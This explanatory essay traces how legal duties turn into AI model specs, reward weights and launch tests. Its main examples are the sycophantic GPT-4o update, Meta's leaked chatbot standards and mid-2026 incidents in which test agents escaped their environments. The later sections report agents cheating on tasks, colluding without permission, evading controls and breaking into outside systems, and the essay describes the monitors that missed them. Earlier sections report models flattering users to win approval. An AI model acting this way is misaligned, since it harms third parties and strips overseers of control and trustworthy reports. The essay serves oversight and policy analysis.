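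| Responsibility | Who should have it under the Code |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit function or equivalent |

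Under the Code, a head of research shares responsibility for systemic risk with the safety team. The Code also asks companies to assign responsibilities at lower levels, so a company could make the leader of post-training responsible for a particular risk. Companies have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and should set incentives, which could include bonuses, that discourage excessive risk-taking.

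OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. The company says it also has internal governance structures and continuing legal and compliance reviews, but it does not name an executive responsible for each risk. It may have done so privately, since its published framework summarizes what it prepares for regulators. The Irish board seems far removed from the people who train the models. Its influence will depend on whether it can see test results before a launch and get someone elsewhere in the company to act on them.

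The Code helps regulators ask who was responsible for a risk, because a company that has assigned the risk to a head of research can't easily claim that nobody was. But like the companies' own frameworks, the Code doesn't automatically cover the harms in most of the American lawsuits. It does not list emotional dependence among the risks that every signatory must assess, so these assignments would cover it only if a developer treated it as a systemic risk.

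### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Two people who left in autumn 2026 publicly criticised how these companies make decisions. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence.

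Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, Amodei called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

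David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that the problem is the company's culture, not a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

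Robinson was well placed to see how safety evidence reached the people who approved launches, so his account of the pace deserves some weight. It also suggests that a company can have the right committees but give them too little time to do their work. But writing a launch report is different from deciding whether to launch, and the coverage of his essay doesn't mention a specific committee whose veto executives ignored. Coxon worked on pretraining, not on the rewards at issue in most of the lawsuits, and he objected to the race as a whole.

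Hubinger's reply shows that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic could publicly agree with a serious accusation. Freedom to criticise the company's direction doesn't include the power to change it, and someone can lead alignment research without being one of the two people who approve a release. Resignations may give employees some influence that the frameworks don't mention, since the companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei's promise came very soon after Coxon left, but a plan to give evaluators permanent access could already have been under way.

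## How does a legal duty become a rule, a reward and a test?

A statute's wording is too general to score a model's responses, so people have to turn it into a reward in stages. Lawyers and policy staff decide what the duty requires, and someone writes a matching rule into the model's spec. Specialists expand the rule into a taxonomy, then write and grade example answers. Engineers build graders that score the model's answers during training. The tests for the finished model are also based on the taxonomy.

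The invented duty from earlier, to take reasonable care to avoid making users emotionally dependent, is useful to follow through these stages because OpenAI has published some of its work on the same problem.

### From the duty to the spec

A lawyer could read this duty narrowly, as a ban on telling users to drop their friends. A broader reading would require the model to detect when someone talks to it for six hours a day and respond. The narrow reading hardly reduces user approval, while the broad one could reduce it a good deal. Lawyers usually make this choice in confidential advice, so outsiders rarely learn what the alternatives were.

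OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the spec. Dozens of people have written parts of it. Many more comment, including staff from research, product, safety, policy and legal, and a broad group from these departments approves the final text. OpenAI describes much of the writing as translating existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into simpler terms. It lists four common reasons for an update: public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes to its behaviour and safety policies, and new products or abilities. The list doesn't mention lawsuits or statutes, so a new legal duty would presumably reach the spec as a policy change, and the person drafting the rule might not know which law prompted it.

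Fewer departments seem to have helped write the first Model Spec, in 2024. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* credits it to members of OpenAI's post-training and product teams, including the co-founder John Schulman. The present arrangement gives lawyers more influence, but it probably also means that many of the people who write rules have never set a reward.

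The drafters also decide how firmly each rule binds the model. OpenAI's hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority among instructions. Everything else is a default, including warmth, directness and avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI keeps the hard rules few because it thinks they limit people's freedom. But a user who asks for a devoted companion can override a default about tone, even though that user may be unable to release the company from a statutory duty. A lawyer worried about users becoming dependent on the model would therefore want a hard rule, at least for some of them. OpenAI has moved in this direction for people under 18, for whom the spec contains additional safeguards.

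### Taxonomies and clinicians

A rule in a spec is still too general to grade answers with. In October 2025 OpenAI amended its spec to clarify that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether a reply does so, for example when the model agrees with a user who complains about a cruel parent.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company makes such rules more specific. OpenAI maps the harms that might occur, measures where they arise, reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts, changes the model through post-training and the product through other measures, and then measures again. As part of this process, staff build taxonomies that describe each type of sensitive conversation and the responses they want and don't want. The taxonomy for emotional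 reliance separates healthy use from warning signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped over several months. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, which a developer can use directly as training examples. Others analysed responses, rated the safety of answers from different models, or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

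OpenAI reports that when several clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. That limits how precisely anyone can enforce the rule. If every response had a right label and each clinician independently got it wrong 15% of the time, two clinicians would agree on about 74% of responses, which is within that range. Taking the majority view of three would cut the error rate to about 6%. But if clinicians disagree because they hold different views about treatment, more votes won't help, and the company has to choose a view.

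The clinicians judged whether a response was clinically sound, whereas a court applying the invented duty would ask whether the company took reasonable care. Clinical opinion would still be good evidence on that point, and much better than a researcher's intuition, but the company can't use it to determine how many bad responses per million would still count as reasonable.

Such conversations are a small share of the total. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, in about 0.03% of messages. If Americans matched the overall rate, the 67.7 million weekly American users in the plaintiffs' estimate would include around 100,000 such people. But a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about three examples, so the company can't rely on ordinary traffic to find enough of them, and someone has to look for difficult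 ones.

### From the taxonomy to a reward

Early reward models learned from contractors who compared answers using written instructions. A change in the rules meant new instructions and new comparisons.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, gave much of this work to a model. The model wrote an answer, criticised it against a written principle and revised it, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and Anthropic used the comparisons to train the reward model. Staff could now change a principle by editing a sentence, but it was harder to tell how much the edit affected the model's behaviour. Interconnects doubts that the behaviour reliably matches the principles.

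OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, made the connection between a rule and a reward easier to inspect. Engineers split a rule into short statements about an answer, such as "the answer apologises" or "the answer passes judgement on the user". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, a formula combines the estimates into a score, and training adds this to the ordinary reward model's score. A lawyer who can't read training code could read the statements and object to one.

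Developers have since combined these approaches. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as a mix of human and AI feedback that compares a model's answers with the developer's written specifications. Some systems also reason about the specification before they answer. OpenAI uses one such technique, deliberative alignment, but calls it an incomplete solution and says different behaviours often need different training methods. In its account of the clinicians' work, OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned their ratings and the taxonomies into reward signals, or how much weight it gave those signals.

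In an invented example of the missing stage, a user writes that they prefer the chatbot to their friends. The developer's grader checks five statements about the reply and adds up the points.

| Statement | Points | Agreeable reply | Careful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acknowledges the user's feelings | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| It doesn't offer the chatbot as a substitute for people | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
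| It encourages contact with other people | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| It reminds the user that they are talking to software | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| It doesn't lecture | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Score on the rule | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A second signal predicts user approval, and gives the agreeable reply 0.9 and the careful one 0.5. If the rule has 80% of the weight, the careful reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. With equal weights it loses by 0.70 to 0.75. The careful reply leads by 0.3 on the rule and trails by 0.4 on approval, so it wins only if the rule's weight, w, satisfies:

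0.3w > 0.4(1 − w)

Training teaches the model to follow the rule only if the rule carries more than about 57% of the weight in the reward. A company could have a sincere policy, a good taxonomy and an accurate grader, and still train its model to break the rule because somebody set that weight at 50%.

The same inequality shows that a lawyer can also change what the model learns without changing the weights. Suppose a lawyer argues that encouraging outside contact is the most important part of the duty, and the developer moves 0.2 points to that statement from the one about substitutes. The agreeable reply now scores 0.4 on the rule, and the careful one still scores 0.9. The careful reply now wins whenever the rule has more than about 44% of the weight. With equal weights, it wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

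Yet a checklist can also teach the model to meet only the letter of a rule. Suppose the agreeable reply adds a stock sentence about calling a friend, which raises its score on the rule to 0.9 and lowers its approval score only slightly, to 0.85. The reply now ties with the careful one on the rule and wins easily on approval, so training favours it whenever the rule's weight is below 100%. The chatbot would then flatter a lonely person for an hour and mention friends at the end of every message. This resembles an employer setting up an equal opportunity office that has no power. Having the grader read the whole conversation would help, as would having clinicians regularly check the highest-scoring answers.

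### The same taxonomy as a test

OpenAI uses its taxonomies to measure models as well as to train them. For each of its three priority areas, it built an automated evaluation with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. It also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for later models. The improved scores OpenAI announced for ChatGPT that October came from these evaluations, but the announcement doesn't give a score that a model must reach before launch.

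Using one taxonomy for both training and testing saves work and keeps the target consistent, but it can also let a mistake in the taxonomy pass unnoticed. Suppose the taxonomy omits the possibility that a model might encourage dependence by remembering birthdays and asking to hear more. Training wouldn't discourage that behavior and the test wouldn't cover it, so the model could score very well and still do what the duty forbids. Having clinicians who hadn't seen the taxonomy write some of the test cases would catch some of these omissions. OpenAI reports that each clinician did one or more of the jobs, so the same person may have written ideal answers and rated the model trained on them.

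It is also hard for a company to estimate its legal exposure from a high score. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so a 5% failure rate on them doesn't mean that 5% of lonely users get a bad answer. To estimate how many people are injured, the company would also need to know how common each kind of conversation is and how often a bad answer leads to harm.

In March 2026, OpenAI released a broader set of evaluations for the whole spec, meant to cover as many of its rules as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI usually writes the spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so some failures are expected. More worrying failures can occur when training accidentally teaches the opposite of a rule, when a real conversation contains a situation that no training set covers, or when a model gives the right answer in training for a reason that fails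 elsewhere. A lawyer who has secured a new rule in the spec therefore still needs to see test results for the model that the company is about to release.

### Meta's content standards

Meta's lawyers approved detailed rules for its chatbots, including some that allowed "sensual" chats with children. Reuters obtained the internal document containing these rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in August 2025. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that it ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

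The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They allowed compliments on a child's attractiveness but ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted disease, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

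Other rules were strict, and barred the chatbot from encouraging people to break the law or giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice with words like "I recommend". Whoever wrote these restrictions and the disclaimer on false stories seems to have been thinking about liability for bad advice and defamation, though this is a guess, because Reuters did not establish who wrote which rule or why. It would explain how a lawyer could sign such a document. A lawyer who is asked whether an answer would expose the company to a claim may approve something no sensible parent would accept, particularly where the law is unsettled. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that the legal questions about AI-generated content are still unanswered, and that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it. Another possibility is that the lawyers missed a few examples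 in the 200 pages.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not revise the other passages that Reuters pointed out, and wouldn't release the new version. If Stone was right about the general policy, the standards contradicted it. A contractor who rates hundreds of answers will probably follow a worked example over a general policy, so the examples deserve at least as much legal attention as the policy.

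Two weeks later, Meta changed how it trained its chatbots to respond to teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that the chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would direct them to professional help on such subjects. Meta also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, described these as "interim changes". Press coverage and political pressure moved the company within weeks, without a court order. The announcement is good evidence that Meta can change training quickly once executives want it to, but not that the chatbots then behaved as promised.

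The leak also did not show how much the standards had shaped the models. US Senator Edward Markey (2025) wrote to Meta in September to ask how staff produced and approved the document, added examples and used it in development, and whether the people who test chatbots by attacking them could see it. He also quoted a 2023 letter in which Meta called it "imperative that we also take feedback and build models on data from teens". A rule against romance with teenagers would compete with any approval signal that Meta built from teenagers' ratings.

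Before the leak, Interconnects had proposed that governments require developers to publish their specs. A developer could then reasonably bear more liability when people misused a behaviour it had trained on purpose than when the model had departed from its spec. Publication would probably have stopped Meta's worst examples, since the company withdrew them as soon as it knew that outsiders would read them. But if written intentions can increase a company's liability, the company may prefer to write a vague spec.

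### Law in three specs from 2026

OpenAI has changed its rule about the law several times. The first version, headed "Comply with applicable laws", barred the model from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that American law doesn't go that far. The second version, in February 2025, barred only actions that themselves break the law, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2026 update keeps a ban on breaking the law among the rules that nobody can override. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the update's description of what those rules are for puts more emphasis on privacy and applicable laws than the previous version did, and less on preventing physical harm. He thinks this is a change for the worse, though most of the main elements appear in both versions.

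A rule that a model must not break the law does little to prevent the lawsuits described earlier. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user doesn't usually commit an offence, and the duties in product liability and consumer protection law fall on OpenAI, not on the model. A model could obey every law that applies to a person in conversation and still expose its developer to billions of dollars in claims. To reduce that exposure, the company has to write rules about conduct that is legal.

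OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec is organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Both ideas are close to negligence law, under which courts consider what harm a reasonable person would have foreseen and often measure professionals against the practice of their peers. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it would help a lawyer who had to connect a duty of care to the spec. Rewards may take time to match the spec. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully meet the new version and that it was exploring new training methods.

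OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists, among the company's goals, protecting its licence to operate from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI explained in March 2026 that such goals guide the interpretation of unclear rules but aren't direct instructions to the model. People at the company are supposed to weigh legal cost when they write a rule, which the model then follows.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgment. It mostly explains the reasons for good conduct, with firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight. It also tells Claude not to help businesses act illegally against their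 own users, for example by breaking consumer protection law. This approach can cover situations no lawyer anticipated, but it is harder to audit, because a reviewer can't look up how much legal harm should count against helpfulness in a given answer, and graders trained on the constitution may weigh the two differently from case to case.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft, which the company opened to public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027. Its best-known rules concern control. Models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026)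 adds that Microsoft partly explained the timing by pointing to recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents. Incidents seem to have prompted the draft more than any statute did. Lawyers and regulators who want the code to include a particular duty can comment before Microsoft trains any model on it, which is an unusual opportunity.

### Training models on the law itself

Some researchers want developers to use the law more directly, an approach Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment and distinguish from regulating AI companies. In its simplest form, a developer trains a model to obey the legal rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to software. A model that markets a product wouldn't make fraudulent claims, and one that helps with a diagnosis would meet the medical standard of care. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act already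 take a step in this direction by mentioning the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Kolt and colleagues argue mainly that law is a more legitimate source of rules for AI than the companies that build it. Companies now write the rules for their own models, often with little public scrutiny, while legislatures and courts make law through processes that citizens can watch and influence. Meta's standards support this argument well, since nobody outside the company could object to the examples until someone leaked them. Kolt and colleagues present the law as a minimum and say developers should add other safeguards.

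A developer that adopted legal alignment would still need examples, graders, weights and tests, and user approval could still outweigh a fraud rule with half its weight, as it did the dependence rule. Legal alignment would mainly change the first stage, where the developer would start from a public rule instead of its own preferred reading of its duties. The developer would also have to decide which areas of law to include, how to interpret them, and how certain it must be that the model complies.

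It can be hard to tell which jurisdiction's law applies, because the user, the developer, the server and anyone else the model's action affects may be in different places. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a model could use location data and consult a regularly updated database of local rules as it answers. A new statute could then affect the model's answers without the usual retraining. This would work best for clear rules, such as a ban on a certain kind of contract. Concepts that depend on a state of mind are harder to test. Fraud, for example, usually requires an intention to deceive, but a grader can check only whether what the model wrote was false.

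Emotional dependence is harder still, because the legal standard depends on which human the model stands in for. A therapist who flatters someone and becomes the only person they talk to could lose their licence, while a friend who does the same has normally broken no law. ChatGPT serves some users as a friend and others as something like a therapist, and occasionally as both in the same conversation, so the developer would have to decide which standard to train towards. Kolt and colleagues hope that models might eventually reason from earlier decisions, as judges do, but courts have so far decided almost nothing about what a chatbot's developer owes a lonely user.

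## How do incidents become new evaluations?

Developers write many of their tests only after a model has misbehaved. The best-documented case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The company published its own account, and The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The GPT-4o update

The thumbs-up reward had helped make the model more flattering during training, but OpenAI could still have caught the fault before launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the model, chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on some users. The users preferred a version that staff called HH. According to four employees, they were also more likely to return to it daily, which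 by then was an important measure of success for the product team.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It praised people extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed the team's concern, and it followed the trial users' preference.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal objection. The difference could matter in court, because overriding a specific warning looks worse than misjudging a vague one. OpenAI therefore had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and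 employees who had objected had a reason to remember it as clear.

Users began complaining immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, staff tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding if it had gone back further. A test that compares each model only with the one before it can miss this kind of drift. Suppose a company rejects any update that raises the share of flattering answers by more than two percentage points. Five updates that each add 1.5 points would all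 pass and raise the share from 5% to 12.5%, whereas a fixed ceiling of 8% would stop the third update.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of each update. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for outsiders to verify its fixes, and asked who had authorised the launch. OpenAI did add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests that autumn, which is consistent with its promise but does not show that a poor result would block a release.

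OpenAI withdrew the update and made its promises months before the first wrongful-death suit against it, which the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed in August 2025. OpenAI may have worried about future claims, but there is no sign of this in either account, and angry users and an embarrassing weekend seem enough to explain its response. Public complaints work well when a fault is conspicuous, but less well when the people a model harms enjoy using it, as someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may.

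### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the company's controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents were trying to cheat on their test and worked together without permission. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

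On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was online by mistake. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

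OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, which are sets of scored tasks on which a model practises.

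Both companies paused without a court order, and the pauses directly affected the people who train models. A pause delays a researcher's own project immediately, while damages come out of a company's general funds, perhaps years later. OpenAI says its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

### From incident to test

Several people usually have to act on an incident before it changes a model. Someone notices the behaviour, and someone decides how serious it is. Investigators look for the cause, and staff write a test that would have caught the problem. Executives or a committee then decide whether failing that test should block a launch. In some cases the developer also changes a reward.

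Detection depends on what a company looks for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They weren't looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company had no similar legal duty to detect distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

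A company can also have the right monitor and not use it. OpenAI already had software that read many models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic initially reported went unnoticed for about three months, and the Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, argued in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have found it. The January incident surfaced in August, about seven months later.

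Triage failed at OpenAI before the attack. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant those messages were. They treated the outage as a security problem, fixed it and restarted the tests, and the attack followed within days. The General Motors engineers who investigated stalling cars similarly did not know that a colleague had approved a new switch.

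At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the environments stayed in use. Reviewers who see many false alarms will start to expect them. OpenAI has tried to counter this for its most severe alerts by expecting staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

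Outsiders can't easily check how well OpenAI handled the warning in May. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently, but according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Most of the public evidence about the missed warning therefore comes from OpenAI's admission, which is believable because it is unflattering, but may be incomplete.

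Finding the cause of an incident is difficult even with full access to the model. OpenAI publicly blamed the problem with its GPT-4o update on several changes acting together. The Times reports that staff traced it to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. These explanations are compatible, but each suggests a different repair. For example, a company that blames the system message can edit a few sentences and leave the reward unchanged.

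Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs that the systems were real. It found no single root cause in training. The July account appeared a week after the search began, so a regulator who had insisted on a quick explanation would have received the wrong one.

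OpenAI found a closer connection to its training objectives. In a training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate forms of cheating became more common, and training then reinforced them. The hacking test worsened the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents kept trying increasingly risky approaches to tasks that may have had no solution.

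**Writing the new test** takes some care, because repeating ordinary tests is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so 1,000 runs from the same pool would have only about a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic instead recreated the circumstances, using a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area and a set-up mistake that let the model leave it. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the incident that most worried Anthropic, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

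The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in this test they were right. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often they would attack a real company. But this is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had made the same claim while it was on the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that its tests probably still have gaps.

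A developer may also have relevant research that it never turns into a launch test. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance when it launched HH, but their work was not yet part of its launch process.

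**A launch gate** needs a pass mark and a description of exactly what the developer is testing. A 30% failure rate is much better than an 80% one, but few companies would accept 30% from an employee with access to their servers. The rate also depends on the safeguards around the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during hacking exercises, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The same model could therefore pass when tested as a product but fail when tested as a research tool. The July attack happened in the research setting, so a gate that applied only to public releases would have come too late.

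**A new reward** affects training most directly. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The agent can therefore earn a reward for giving up, which it couldn't do in the impossible hacking tasks.

Anthropic has experimental evidence that removing a flawed training environment does more than stop a model from learning one way to cheat. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. However, Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training explains every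 incident.

New rewards can also go wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on another model, partly because the model had learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. If a developer trains a model on copies of an incident, the model may also score well on those copies only because it has learned to recognise them. Anthropic kept a separate test out of training to check whether its models' reasoning about evidence had improved.

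Some incidents lead to a new policy but no change to the model. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued about Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, whose users often became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

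### What reporting laws require

Reporting laws could make this process less dependent on a company's own choices. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone tampers with, steals or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
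- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in a test designed to elicit the deception.

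New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines.

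| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU, under the AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Regular updates and a final report, including a root-cause analysis |
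| One suicide after conversations with a chatbot | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| Flattery or dependence without serious injury | Not covered | Not covered | Generally not covered |

The GPT-4o update would not have counted in either state, even though it reached hundreds of millions of people. A lawyer might argue that a "loss of control" caused a user's suicide, but a model that flatters people because its developer rewarded approval is doing roughly what it learned to do. In Europe, the word "indirectly" could let a regulator include more cases, but someone would still have to connect the death to the model.

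An incident report in California needs only the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither state requires the developer to find the cause or add a test. SB 53 might still lead to new tests indirectly, because large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and follow what they publish. If a company promised to add a test after every incident, the state could penalise it for failing to do so, though the company could avoid this by making a vaguer promise.

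New York's wording should make it harder to delay a report by avoiding a conclusion, because the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, one team had seen warning signs in May that the leaders in charge in July didn't understand. If the research team's knowledge starts the 72 hours, the company has a strong reason to get researchers' observations to its lawyers quickly.

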